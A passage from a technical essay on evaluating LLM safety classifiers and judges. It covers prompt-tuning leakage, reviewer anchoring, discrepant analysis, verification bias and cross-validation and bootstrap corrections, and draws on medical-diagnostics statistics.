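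The paper's rule for counting labels has held up better. A labelled example counts as used if it influenced any decision, including the wording of the prompt. By that rule, a judge with five examples in its prompt and wording tuned on 400 conversations has used at least 400 labels. Perez and colleagues also ask researchers to report every prompt they considered and how many times they ran the test, ideally once.

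### Rewriting the instructions after reading errors

A policy lead who reads the judge's mistakes and adds a rule can fit the prompt to the gold set without copying any text from it. Dropping the items she read and scoring the rest doesn't give a fair test of the new prompt. Suppose the judge made 60 errors on 400 conversations and she read all 60. The old prompt got the other 340 right, so the new prompt can match its score on them but not beat it. If she had instead read errors from 200 conversations and nobody had run the judge on the other 200, those 200 would still be a holdout.

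*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) measured an extreme case of this. GPT-5 rewrote prompts for smaller models after reading their answers alongside the correct ones. Accuracy on the test items was 95.3% when GPT-5 received those items as feedback and 73.4% when it did not. The 22-point difference may reflect answers copied into the prompt as well as rules fitted to the errors, because the setup doesn't separate the two. A person who reads a few errors and adds one sentence to the prompt would normally inflate accuracy much less.

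Their main experiments held out the test items. GPT-5 read errors on one set of items, and the program chose among the rewritten prompts by their accuracy on a validation set of 14 to 32 items. After the first round, the validation set also supplied feedback. In the 17 runs that returned a rewritten prompt, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on validation items and 5.2 points on test items, so about a third of the gain did not carry over to new items. Three of the 12 runs that improved on validation items got worse on test items.

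The task most like a safety judge's was deciding whether a piece of evidence counts as hearsay under US law. On the 25 validation items, GPT-4o-mini gained 12 points and GPT-4.1 Mini gained 20. On the 49 test items, GPT-4o-mini lost two points and GPT-4.1 Mini gained two. Each was a net change of one item, but GPT-4o-mini's new prompt corrected eight errors and introduced nine, and GPT-4.1 Mini's corrected seven and introduced six. A rule written to fix errors someone has read can cause new errors on items nobody checked.

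Lumer and colleagues found a larger fall with a different kind of system, a research agent that answers questions with citations. An optimisation program called GEPA used an LLM to read the agent's work and feedback on it, then rewrite the agent's instructions. The study used 24 tasks for training, 24 for validation and 500 for testing.

| | Starting prompt | Chosen prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
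| 24 validation tasks | 0.672 | 0.874 | 0.202 |
| 500 test tasks | 0.702 | 0.781 | 0.079 |

Scores range from 0 to 1 and reward correct answers with sound citations. About 40% of the validation gain carried over to new topics. The starting prompt accounts for 0.030 of the shortfall because it scored that much lower on the validation tasks than on the test tasks, which made the improvement look bigger. The other 0.093 comes from the chosen prompt, which did better on the tasks used to choose it.

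Nearly half of that prompt, by word count, consisted of answers to training questions. Lumer and colleagues tested the prompt on those questions and found that the copied answers earned no extra reward. They attribute the gap instead to choosing the winning prompt on 24 tasks with a noisy judge. The design supports this explanation, because the training and validation questions had no topics in common, so the copied answers could hardly have helped on validation. The result also shows that a model can fail on items printed in its prompt, contrary to the assumption behind the *m/n* formula. Knowing an answer was not enough here because the reward depended mostly on citations. The task is easier for a safety judge that only has to repeat a label.

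The gain that carried over seems to have come from general advice. A hand-written version of the advice GEPA found gave most of the same improvement. When GEPA received a single overall score instead of separate comments on each part of the reward, its prompts did worse than the starting prompt on new topics. Reading the reasons for errors is therefore useful. A team shouldn't avoid it just to protect its gold set, but it does need other items for the final score.

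*HALLMARK* (2026) used GEPA to improve a prompt for detecting invented citations with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and optimised it only on development items. All the reported figures come from 831 test items that the optimiser never used, so tuning on the test items can't have inflated the small model's score. With the improved prompt, Haiku caught 74.6% of the invented citations, while the larger Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.0% with an untuned prompt and a similar false positive rate.

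*TextReg* (2026) describes how optimised prompts grow longer and collect narrow instructions that suit the training sample. Such a prompt may do well on new items from the same source and badly on harder or slightly different ones, so a holdout from that source can fail to reveal the weakness. The worse performance reflects a change in the data rather than optimism in the original estimate, but both problems come from rules written for particular cases.

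### One judge tuned and four others tested

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) fitted a prompt to one judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, which rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully a generated text reported the data it came from. They labelled 540 texts for tuning and held out another 108, sampled in the same way. They then revised the prompt repeatedly to make the model's ratings match the human labels on the 540.

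After finishing the prompt, they ran DeepSeek and three other models on both samples, including GPT-5.6 Sol at two levels of reasoning effort. The table gives weighted kappa and the percentage of ratings that matched the human label exactly. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect and 0 is chance) and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Judge | Kappa, 540 tuning texts | Kappa, 108 held-out texts | Exact match, tuning | Exact match, held-out |
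|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 0.776 | 0.755 | 67.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 | 0.739 | 66.7% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 | 0.750 | 65.4% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 54.8% | 48.1% |

DeepSeek's exact matches dropped by 6.7 points, but the standard error of that difference is about five points, so the drop is hard to interpret by itself. Harder held-out texts are an unlikely explanation, because the other judges' exact matches rose by about four points and their kappas hardly changed on average. Compared with them, DeepSeek lost 11 points. Kochelka and colleagues conclude that the prompt probably overfitted. This is the most likely explanation, although 108 texts are too few to estimate how much it overfitted.

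The sampling may partly explain why DeepSeek's overall agreement was low. The team used DeepSeek's early ratings to balance the samples, which would bring in more texts that it had rated low, some of them by mistake. Other judges would not be at the same disadvantage. But if the team drew both samples in the same way, this doesn't explain why agreement fell from one to the other.

All five settings used the same prompt, fitted to the same 540 labels, and only DeepSeek, the model used for the fitting, shows a clear drop. The edits corrected DeepSeek's mistakes, and the other models probably make different ones. A team that tunes a prompt with one model and then switches to another may therefore get a nearly fair score for the new model from the old tuning items. Three models are weak evidence for a general rule, though, and a new version of the same model might well repeat the old one's mistakes.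 If the team tries several new models and keeps the one with the best score, the selection effect returns.

The choice of judge affected the result on the study's main question, whether models report false data less faithfully than true data. Kimi K3 rated texts based on false data 0.049 points lower, while DeepSeek rated them 0.177 points lower. With DeepSeek as the only judge, the effect would have looked more than three times as large.

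### Two studies with very few labels

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) used separate items for prompt examples and testing. Five experts rated a chemistry assistant's answers to 30 questions on four qualities, such as completeness. The team chose eight few-shot examples for the judge's prompt from a pool of 20 answers, then scored the judge on the ten answers outside the pool. The judge's alignment with the experts' majority vote rose from 0.80 to 0.86.

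Ten answers with four ratings each make 40 judgements, and the alignment measure gives half credit when the judge is one step away from the experts. The gain is therefore a net improvement of five single steps. The 40 judgements are not independent, since an unusual answer can affect all four of its ratings.

The near-copy problem may apply here too. The 30 questions came from a set of 100, made up of 20 basic questions in five wordings each, with different molecules filled in. If the team had drawn questions at random, each test question would have had a 29% chance of sharing its basic question with at least one of the eight examples in the prompt. On average, this would have affected about three of the ten test questions.

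Other figures in the paper separate tuning data from test data less cleanly. Granqvist and colleagues report that the examples reduced the judge's strictness on completeness from an average of −0.12 to −0.08, or from seven one-step disagreements to five. Those averages are correct only if the team divided by all 30 answers, so they seem to include the eight printed in the prompt. The judge model had also scored best of four models compared on the same 30 answers, including the ten used for the final score.

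The baseline is puzzling too. The paper reports 16 one-step disagreements between judge and experts across all 30 answers, which would give an alignment of about 0.93. An alignment of 0.80 on only ten answers implies the same total loss of credit. Unless every disagreement fell among those ten, the two figures must come from different runs or different ways of scoring. The second possibility would be reason not to read much into a gain of 0.06.

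In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) tested small language models as judges of regulatory compliance on 49 labelled cases covering five criteria, including privacy and transparency. In one preliminary experiment, Dussert added five labelled examples per criterion to the prompt and scored the judges on 44 cases. Agreement with the labels rose by 11.8, 8.3 and 5.1 points for three models and fell by 0.2 points for the fourth.

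Dussert doesn't say where the prompt examples came from. There were 25, five for each of five criteria, and removing them from the 49 cases would have left 24 for testing, not 44. The examples may have been written separately, with five cases dropped for another reason, such as malformed answers. They may also have come from the 49 cases and stayed in the test, so overlap can't be ruled out.

By the formula's rough estimate, agreement would have risen by about 16 to 28 points, depending on the model, if 25 of the 44 cases had been in the prompt and the judges had got them all right. None of the actual gains is that large, which is evidence against complete overlap with perfect copying. The results could fit either partial overlap or full overlap with small models that don't reliably copy labels.

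Even without overlap, the sample is too small to establish gains of this size. Dussert puts the margin of error for a single criterion at about 15 points if the four yes-or-no questions in each case are independent, and closer to 30 if they are not. Across all 44 cases, the margin is about 13 points when each case is treated as one observation. The model whose overall score barely changed gained 43.7 points on one criterion and lost 30 on another.

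Comparing two prompts on the same cases gives a smaller margin of error, because only the verdicts that change affect the comparison. If a new prompt changes 15% of verdicts from wrong to right or the reverse, a team would need about 160 fresh items for a six-point gain to equal its 95% margin of error. If it changes 30%, roughly the rate in the hearsay experiments, the team would need more than 300.

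## Reviewed labels that depend on the classifier's output

A team can keep its tuning and test items strictly apart and still report a score that is too high if the classifier's verdict affects which items people review or what label they give. In the earlier cases, the gold labels influenced the classifier, but here the classifier influences the labels. Splitting the items doesn't remove this bias, because the labels on both sides came from the same process. Collecting more labels in the same way doesn't remove it either, because the bias doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

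### Reviewers who see the verdict first

Showing people the model's answer and asking them to confirm or correct it looks like an easy way to get reviewed labels. Suppose a reviewer working alone would always give the right label but, after seeing a wrong verdict, accepts it with probability *s*. A classifier with a true accuracy of *a* then appears to have an accuracy of

$$a + s(1-a)$$

If *a* is 0.90, the apparent accuracy is 0.92 when reviewers accept a fifth of the wrong verdicts and 0.96 when they accept three-fifths.

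In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much suggestions from language models change people's labels. They asked crowdworkers which of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, applied to each of 200 excerpts from community conversations about COVID-19 in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. One group worked unaided, and other groups saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1.

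GPT-4's suggestions had an average F1 of 0.47 against the unaided group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen the suggestions. For Llama, F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Each model's output was the same in both comparisons, so the whole rise came from the change in labels. The rise was generally largest for themes on which the model and the unaided group had disagreed most. GPT-4's F1 went from 0.20 to 0.76 for health education, but was 0.81 both times for discussion of life after the pandemic.

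When people worked without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, majorities chose 40% of the themes it suggested. When people could see the suggestions, majorities chose 81% to 87% of them, whether or not the interface said that they came from an AI. The share that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance. A team that judges labels by how often reviewers agree would have taken this rise as a sign of better labels. People took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, but the aided groups also had to rate the suggestions.

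Some of the rise in F1 may reflect better labels, because a suggestion can help a hurried crowdworker notice a theme they would have missed. The agreement between the two models doesn't show how much of the rise comes from better labels. GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other with an F1 of 0.62, about what we would expect if each model really scored 0.79 and they made their mistakes independently (0.79² = 0.62). A better test would be to score each model against the labels people made with the other model's suggestions.

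The task was also more open to influence than most safety labelling. Unaided crowdworkers often disagreed about the themes, and Schroeder and colleagues point out that specialists might be less easily swayed. A trained reviewer with a detailed policy would probably accept fewer wrong verdicts. But if the reviewer accepts even one in ten, a classifier with a true accuracy of 0.90 will have a measured accuracy of 0.91. That error is about as large as the likely effect of choosing one threshold on 300 labels.

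In *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, Dietz argues against having people verify and correct a judge at all. She cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024) in which people who saw the system's assessment first usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. Time pressure makes this worse. If the team reuses the corrected verdicts as examples in the judge's prompt, the errors that reviewers let through become part of the judge's instructions.

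### Criteria that change during the review

Labelling each item before seeing any verdict removes the anchoring. Dietz considers this safer but objects that it leaves people alone with a hard task. Scoring a long answer against complicated criteria is slow, and two people may read the criteria differently. Shankar and colleagues (2024), whose work Dietz summarises, also found that people refine their criteria as they grade outputs, which they called criteria drift. They found that some criteria depend on the particular outputs people read, so nobody could have written them down in advance.

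A safety reviewer might label the first request for help reading a partner's messages as safe, then decide after five similar conversations that such requests are unsafe. The early and late labels then follow different policies, which adds noise to any classifier's score and favours the classifier under test if its output prompted the change. Someone who reads a classifier's well-argued explanations for 50 conversations may agree with it more often on the next 50, even when its verdicts are hidden. A team can reduce the problem by using the tuning items to settle the policy before anyone labels the test items, though new items will probably still raise new questions.

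Dietz proposes that experts decide which pieces of information matter for each request, and that an LLM then searches the outputs for them. This may suit long research answers, where most of the work is reading. A safety label produced this way would still depend on an LLM. If the LLM overlooks the sentence that makes a conversation unsafe, the gold label will be wrong, and a similar judge is likely to make the same mistake. The objection to labelling without an LLM's help is also weaker for safety, since deciding whether a conversation is safe under a written policy is easier than giving a long answer a numerical score.

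### Rechecking only the disagreements

In the example of 400 conversations, the judge's verdict differed from the label 60 times. Most teams would suspect that some of those labels are wrong and ask an expert to recheck those 60. Even if the expert is right every time, the judge's measured accuracy will usually be too high.

Let *c* be the classifier's verdict on an item, *y* the first label and *t* the correct label. There are only two possible labels, so when *c* and *y* differ, exactly one of them is right. After the recheck, the classifier gets credit for the disagreements in which it was right and for every item on which it agreed with the first label:

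$$\text{apparent accuracy} = P(c=t,\; y\neq t) + P(c=y)$$

The agreements include items that both got right and items that both got wrong:

$$P(c=y) = P(c=t,\; y=t) + P(c\neq t,\; y\neq t)$$

Adding the two cases in which *c* = *t* gives the true accuracy, so

$$\text{apparent accuracy} = \text{true accuracy} + P(\text{classifier and first label both wrong})$$

Suppose the first reviewers mislabel 5% of items, and a second review corrects their labels only where they disagree with the classifier's. Items that both the first reviewers and the classifier get wrong will then count as correct. If the classifier's true accuracy is 0.90 and its mistakes are independent of the reviewers', both will be wrong on 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of items, and its measured accuracy will be 0.905. If three in five of the reviewers' mistakes fall on items that the classifier also gets wrong, both will be wrong on 3%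 of items, and its measured accuracy will be 0.93. This much overlap could happen if both miss the same coded language, if the classifier learned from the same reviewers' earlier labels, or if the reviewers saw its verdicts.

The recheck can still be an improvement on leaving the labels alone. If *a* is the true accuracy, *e* the error rate of the first labels and *p* the share of items that both got wrong, the classifier's accuracy against the original labels is

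$$P(c=y) = a - e + 2p$$

With *e* at 5%, this gives 0.86 when *p* is 0.5% and 0.91 when *p* is 3%. In the first case, rechecking the disagreements moves the estimate from four points too low to half a point too high. In the second, it increases the error from one point to three. Rechecking makes the estimate more accurate if the classifier shares fewer than a third of the reviewers' mistakes, but a team can't know whether it does without looking at some of the agreements.

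The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells makers of medical tests not to calculate accuracy in this way. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) includes an example with 220 patients, 51 of whom have the condition. A company compares its new test with an imperfect older one and then uses the best available method to settle the nine disagreements. The FDA's counts give these results for the new test:

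| | Compared with the older test | After rechecking disagreements | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Overall accuracy | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |

The new test was right about 212 patients. It was wrong about seven others, but the older test made the same errors and nobody rechecked those patients, so the new test appears to have been right about 219. Six of the seven had the condition, and both tests missed it. These six are counted as healthy people whom the new test correctly cleared, which is why its sensitivity is so inflated.

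The FDA notes that settling the disagreements by coin toss would also raise the apparent agreement, because rechecking only the disagreements can add agreements but can't remove any. With nine disagreements, the coin toss would raise overall agreement from 95.9% to 98.0% on average.

### The dispute over discrepant analysis

Medical researchers call this practice discrepant analysis, and it was popular for a good reason. In the 1990s, laboratories began to detect chlamydia by copying tiny amounts of the bacterium's DNA. The established method, growing the bacteria in culture, missed many infections. When the new tests detected those infections, the results looked like false positives. Retesting the specimens on which the two methods disagreed seemed a fair way to correct this.

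Hadgu (1996) objected in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* that the resulting sensitivity and specificity are too high even when a perfect test settles the disagreements. Miller reached a similar conclusion in a 1998 article subtitled "when two wrongs do not make a right". Green, Black and Johnson (1998) defended the practice in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, arguing that the bias in specificity was small and generally less than the bias from relying on culture alone. Hadgu later disputed this in *Discrepant analysis* with an example from the published literature, and also objected on principle to giving a new test any part in deciding who is really ill.

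Both sides can find support in the FDA's example. Rechecking reduced the error in specificity from 2.2 points too low to 0.6 points too high, as Green and colleagues would expect. But it increased the error in sensitivity from 4.6 points too high to 11.5 points too high. In a safety classifier, even the small remaining error in specificity would leave about 5,900 false alarms uncounted per million harmless conversations.

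The critics of discrepant analysis largely won the argument. In *Discrepant Analysis*, a commentary for microbiologists, McAdam (2000) argued that the method favours the test under evaluation. In *Author's Reply*, McAdam (2001) called it unacceptable and was disappointed that laboratories still used it so often. The FDA states in its guidance that it knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the disagreements alone.

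Researchers can investigate disagreements without changing the score. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infected joints, reports the findings of extra tests on the disputed specimens but calculates the panel's performance from the original results. A safety team could likewise publish the number of labels that an expert would overturn beside the unrevised F1.

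*Automated Scoring of Chromogenic Media for Detection of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus* describes a case closer to that of a safety classifier. Software read photographs of culture plates for signs of drug-resistant bacteria, and supervisors re-examined the images where the software and the laboratory technologist disagreed. They found some colonies that the technologist had missed, but this kind of review can't find colonies that both the technologist and the software missed.

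Reviewing only the disagreements is enough, however, to compare two classifiers on the same items. In the FDA's example, the new test was right in eight of the nine disagreements and the older test in one. The guidance says that this shows which test is right more often but not by how much. That seems too cautious for overall accuracy, because patients for whom both tests were right or both were wrong affect the two totals equally. The new test was right for 212 patients and the older one for 205, a difference of seven, which is eight minus one. Cheng, Macaluso and colleagues (2001), in *Relative Accuracy of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests and Culture in Detecting Chlamydia*, used relative measures for a similar reason, since earlier studies had confirmed only some of their results. A team choosing between two classifiers can therefore review only the items on which they disagree, as long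 as it doesn't report the winner's accuracy from those items.

### Labelling a sample of the agreements

Estimating accuracy itself requires checking at least some of the agreements. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) did this well in a study of financial question answering. One LLM judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, decided whether answers were correct, and a second, Claude Sonnet 5, judged 3,000 of the same answers without access to DeepSeek's verdicts. The judges disagreed on 252. One of the researchers then labelled all the disagreements and a sample of 252 agreements, following written rules and without seeing either verdict or which model had written the answer.

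Disagreements made up half of the sample but only 8.4% of the 3,000 answers, so Ye and colleagues weighted disagreements and agreements by their shares of the full set. After weighting, DeepSeek matched the human label on 91.4% of answers and Claude on 90.0%. Without the weights, DeepSeek's figure would have been about 76%, because the sample contained so many of the hardest cases.

The published figures also imply that both judges differed from the human on about 5% of all answers, compared with about 0.9% if their mistakes had been independent. If the team had labelled only the 252 answers on which the judges disagreed and assumed that the agreements were right, DeepSeek would have appeared to be about 96.5% accurate, five points too high.

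Two LLMs may share more mistakes than an LLM and a person do, so the excess could be smaller when the first labels come from people. The 5% also includes any mistakes the researcher made on items where both judges were right, and these can't be counted because only one person did the labelling. Sampling error in the agreements gives the 91.4% a standard error of about 1.3 points. Still, five points is a large error for a procedure that many teams would regard as careful, and finding it took only 252 extra labels.

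The same design works on 400 conversations. Suppose the expert rechecks the 60 where the judge and the label disagree, and finds that the judge was right in 15. The judge's accuracy appears to rise from 340/400, or 0.85, to 355/400, or 0.89. The expert then labels a random quarter of the 340 agreements, 85 conversations, without seeing the verdicts, and finds three where the judge and the label were both wrong. That suggests about 12 shared mistakes among the 340, which lowers the estimate to 343/400, or 0.86. The standard error from checking only a quarter of the agreements is about 1.5 percentage points.

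### Reviewing only what the classifier flagged

In live use, people mostly review what the classifier flags. Their labels give a fair estimate of precision but can't be used to estimate recall, because nobody looks for the unsafe items the classifier missed.

Suppose a classifier flags 200 of 10,000 messages, and reviewers find that 150 of the 200 are unsafe. Precision is 75%. If the team counts only these messages, recall is 150/150, or 100%, however many unsafe messages got through. So the team also reviews a random 490 of the 9,800 unflagged messages and finds five unsafe ones. Each of the 490 represents 20 messages, so about 100 unsafe messages went unflagged:

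$$\text{recall} = \frac{150}{150 + 5\times 20} = 0.60$$

If someone puts all the reviewed messages in one spreadsheet and forgets the weights, recall comes out at 150/155, or 97%.

| | Counting reviewed messages only | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 75% | 75% |
| Recall | 97% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 9.3% | 0.5% |

The spreadsheet also overstates the false positive rate. It contains only 535 safe messages, 50 of them flagged, while the full set contains about 9,750 safe messages. The unweighted figures make the classifier seem to catch a much larger share of unsafe messages, and flag a much larger share of safe ones, than it does.

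Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, in a guide for emergency physicians, include this among the common faults in studies of medical tests, under the name partial verification bias. Doctors tend to order an invasive test mainly for patients whose first test was positive, so the confirmed cases are not typical of everyone tested. Begg and Greenes (1983) showed how to correct for it. If $f$ is the share of items that the classifier flags, $u_1$ the unsafe share among reviewed flagged items, and $u_0$ the unsafe share among reviewed unflagged items, then

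$$\text{recall} = \frac{f\,u_1}{f\,u_1 + (1-f)\,u_0}$$

In the example this is 0.015/(0.015 + 0.010), or 60% again.

The correction assumes that, among messages with the same verdict, unsafe ones are no more likely to be reviewed than safe ones. A random sample meets this condition, but user complaints don't. If the 490 unflagged messages had come from complaints and 50 of them were unsafe, the formula would give an estimate of 1,000 missed unsafe messages and a recall of 13%. The team should count the messages from complaints separately, each with a weight of one, and draw a random sample from the rest.

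Weighting removes the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty, because the estimate of 100 missed messages is based on only five that reviewers found. A 95% interval for the number missed runs from about 32 to 232, which puts recall between about 39% and 82%. If the team reviewed 1,960 unflagged messages and found 20 unsafe ones, the recall estimate would still be 60%, but the interval would narrow to about 49% to 71%. A team that doesn't want to review that many messages can honestly report only precision, as long as nobody then claims that the classifier catches most unsafe messages.

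A public data set can have the same fault without anyone noticing. Most of the "safe" labels in the Taiwanese data set that Chu and colleagues built rest on low scores from two classifiers, so an unsafe prompt that both missed would be labelled safe. A new classifier that also missed the prompt would be scored as correct, while one that flagged it would be scored as making a false positive. Labels taken from a platform's past decisions, as in the study of risky accounts at Xiaohongshu, can also favour models that resemble the platform's earlier systems.

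### Dropping the items in dispute

A team short of time may delete the items on which a model and a reviewer disagree, because the labels seem doubtful. If the model is the classifier under test, it agrees with the label on every remaining item, so its measured accuracy is 100%. Few people would trust that figure, but the problem is harder to notice when a different model did the filtering.

Suppose a team has 1,000 correctly labelled items and deletes the 100 on which last year's version of its classifier disagreed with the label. This year's version also gets 100 of the 1,000 wrong, and 60 of those are mistakes that the old version made. It gets only 40 of the remaining 900 wrong, so its accuracy appears to be 95.6% instead of 90%. If the two versions had shared only ten mistakes, as we would expect by chance, its accuracy would have stayed at 90%. The filter therefore favours classifiers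 that make the same mistakes as the one used for filtering, and a comparison with another company's model on the same 900 items would be unfair.

The FDA warns against leaving out difficult cases and asks companies to report how many results they omitted. When a medical test can return an unclear result, the FDA suggests calculating performance twice, once counting unclear results as positive and once counting them as negative.

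A safety team can calculate how much disputed labels could affect a classifier's measured accuracy. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items are in dispute and the classifier is right on 855 of the other 950. Its accuracy is 85.5% if it is wrong about all 50 and 90.5% if it is right about all of them. This range of five percentage points equals the disputed share of the data. If that is too wide for the team, it needs to have those 50 items labelled by someone who hasn't seen the classifier's output.

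## Estimating performance when labels are too few to split

Holding labels back removes the upward bias from a score but leaves fewer items to calculate it from. Suppose a team has 40 unsafe conversations, tunes its judge on half and tests it on the rest. The judge catches 18 of the 20 in the test half, a recall of 0.90, with a 95% interval from about 0.70 to 0.97. That result is consistent with a judge that misses anywhere from about 3% to 30% of unsafe conversations.

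This is the Wilson interval. For a share $\hat p$ of *n* items, with *z* = 1.96, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The more familiar interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side, would run from 0.77 to an impossible 1.03. If the judge had caught all 20, it would have zero width, while Wilson's would run from 0.84 to 1. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small evaluations and found that the familiar 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 items. Wilson intervals stayed close to their stated level even in much smaller samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson intervals for yes-or-no results.

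The best argument for reusing labels is that these intervals are so wide. Let *s* be the standard error of a score measured on all the items. Testing on half of them doubles the variance, so the average squared error is 2*s*². Testing on all of them gives an average squared error of roughly *s*² plus the square of the optimism, which is lower whenever the optimism is smaller than *s*. With 40 unsafe conversations and a recall of 0.90, *s* is 4.7 points. In the depression study, choosing a cut-off inflated sensitivity by 4.9 points with 20 cases and 2.2 points with 51, so with 40, reusing the labels would probably give a better estimate, and probably a better threshold too.

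But that calculation covers only the choice of one threshold. If the team also compared prompts, the optimism is larger by an unknown amount. It also inflates scores most for the system the team tuned hardest, so it can reverse a comparison between two judges. Statisticians have developed several ways to use every label for both tuning and testing while removing most of the optimism.

### Choosing the threshold on all folds but one

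Cross-fitting suits a team that has a finished prompt and needs only a threshold.

1. Divide the labelled conversations at random into five parts, called folds, with the same share of unsafe conversations in each. Keep near-copies in the same fold.
2. Set one fold aside and choose the threshold on the other four, by a rule written down beforehand, such as "highest F1".
3. Apply that threshold to the fold set aside and record the verdicts.
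4. Repeat until every fold has had its turn.
5. Calculate precision, recall and F1 from all the recorded verdicts together.
6. Choose the threshold for actual use by applying the same rule to all the conversations.

The threshold for classifying each conversation is chosen without that conversation's label. Goehausen and Sousa used a version of this procedure to compute their F1 scores on unseen folds.

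The result estimates how well the rule does on average when a team applies it to four-fifths of the data, not how well the team's final threshold does. For example, suppose the rule is to put the threshold just above the highest safe score, and the team has 100 safe conversations and leaves out one at a time. Only the highest-scoring conversation causes a false alarm when it is left out, so the cross-fitted false positive rate is always exactly 1%. That is almost identical to the expected true rate of 1/101. But the estimate is 1% whether the sample is lucky or unlucky, so it can't show whether the final threshold is much worse than average.

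*Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* makes the same distinction between a procedure for building classifiers and one specific classifier. *Estimating misclassification error* advises against using cross-validation to estimate the error of one trained classifier.

A common mistake is to choose the threshold on all the data and then average its score over five folds. If the prompt and threshold are the same in every fold, the average reproduces the score on the whole set. This explains why five-fold cross-validation didn't help in the simulation by Tong and colleagues.

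The team can put a Wilson interval around the cross-fitted recall, but the interval is only approximate. Any two of the five thresholds share three-quarters of the labels used to set them, so the verdicts are not fully independent.

### Nested cross-validation for prompts and models

If the team also chooses between prompts or models, that choice has to happen inside the folds too.

1. List every prompt and model under consideration, and write down the rule for choosing between them.
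2. Divide the conversations into five folds and set one aside.
3. On the other four, choose the prompt, model and threshold. Cross-fit each prompt's threshold within those four folds, so that a prompt can't win because of one lucky gap in its scores.
4. Score the winning combination on the fold set aside.
5. Repeat for the other folds and pool the verdicts.
6. Make the final choice by the same rule on all the conversations.

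This estimates the average performance of the whole selection procedure, again on four-fifths of the data. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces the idea to the statistician Stone, who called it "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice".

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, showed how much cross-validation can underestimate error without an outer loop. They generated data sets of 40 samples, 20 from each of two classes, with 6,000 measurements per sample and no real difference between the classes, so any classifier would get half of new samples wrong. When they tried many settings and reported the lowest cross-validated error, it averaged 37.8% for one type of classifier and 41.7% for another. For the first type, it was below 30% in 18.5% of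 the data sets.

Nested cross-validation raised the first figure to 54.2%, which is slightly too pessimistic. A likely cause is that leaving out one sample leaves 19 of its class and 20 of the other, which tilts the classifier towards the wrong answer. Keeping the unsafe share equal across folds avoids most of this tilt. Varma and Simon attribute the excess to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but that can't be the reason, because more data would not help a classifier when there is nothing to learn. In a second test, where the classes did differ, the nested estimate was 35.3% and the true error 32.0%. Training on fewer samples may explain part of that gap.

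Nested cross-validation takes little extra compute for an LLM judge. With ten prompts and 400 conversations, the team collects 4,000 scores once and reuses them to choose and test prompts in every fold. If a prompt contains labelled examples from the same 400 conversations, however, the team has to draw new examples from the four tuning folds for each test fold and run the judge again.

The five folds may select different prompts, so the pooled score doesn't measure the performance of any single judge. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* describes this as a problem of interpretation and expresses reservations about recommending nesting for a choice between entire classification methods. The disagreement between folds is useful to a team choosing prompts, because if five overlapping samples favour four different prompts, the labels are not enough to distinguish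 between those prompts.

### Subtracting the estimated optimism

The bootstrap is meant to correct the resubstitution estimate. *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods* (Iba, Shinozaki and colleagues, 2021) describes the version that medical researchers use most and credits it to Harrell.

1. Make all the choices on the full set of *n* items and record the apparent score, $\theta_{app}$.
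2. Draw *n* items at random from the set, putting each one back before the next draw. Some items appear several times and others not at all.
3. Make every choice afresh on this new sample.
4. Score the resulting classifier on the new sample and on the original set.
5. Repeat *B* times, usually at least 200, and average the differences.
6. Subtract that average from the apparent score.

$$\theta_{corrected} = \theta_{app} - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(\theta_{b,\,boot}-\theta_{b,\,orig}\right)$$

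The result estimates how well the finished classifier would perform on new items, assuming its optimism is about average for the procedure that produced it.

Iba and colleagues give an example with 2,188 heart attack patients, 6.2% of whom died within 30 days. A model with 17 predictors had an apparent AUC of 0.832, and a model with eight had 0.819. Corrected for optimism, the AUCs were 0.811 and 0.810, so the larger model's advantage shrank from 0.013 to 0.001.

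The correction can be too small because each new sample contains about 63% of the original items, so the original set is not a fresh test. The threshold set just above all 100 safe scores is an extreme case. The new sample usually includes the top-scoring safe conversation, and the new threshold then causes no false alarms on the original set. The corrected false positive rate is about 0.57%, compared with an expected true rate of 0.99%.

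Efron's .632 estimator deals with the overlap by using the average score on the items missing from each sample, $\theta_{out}$:

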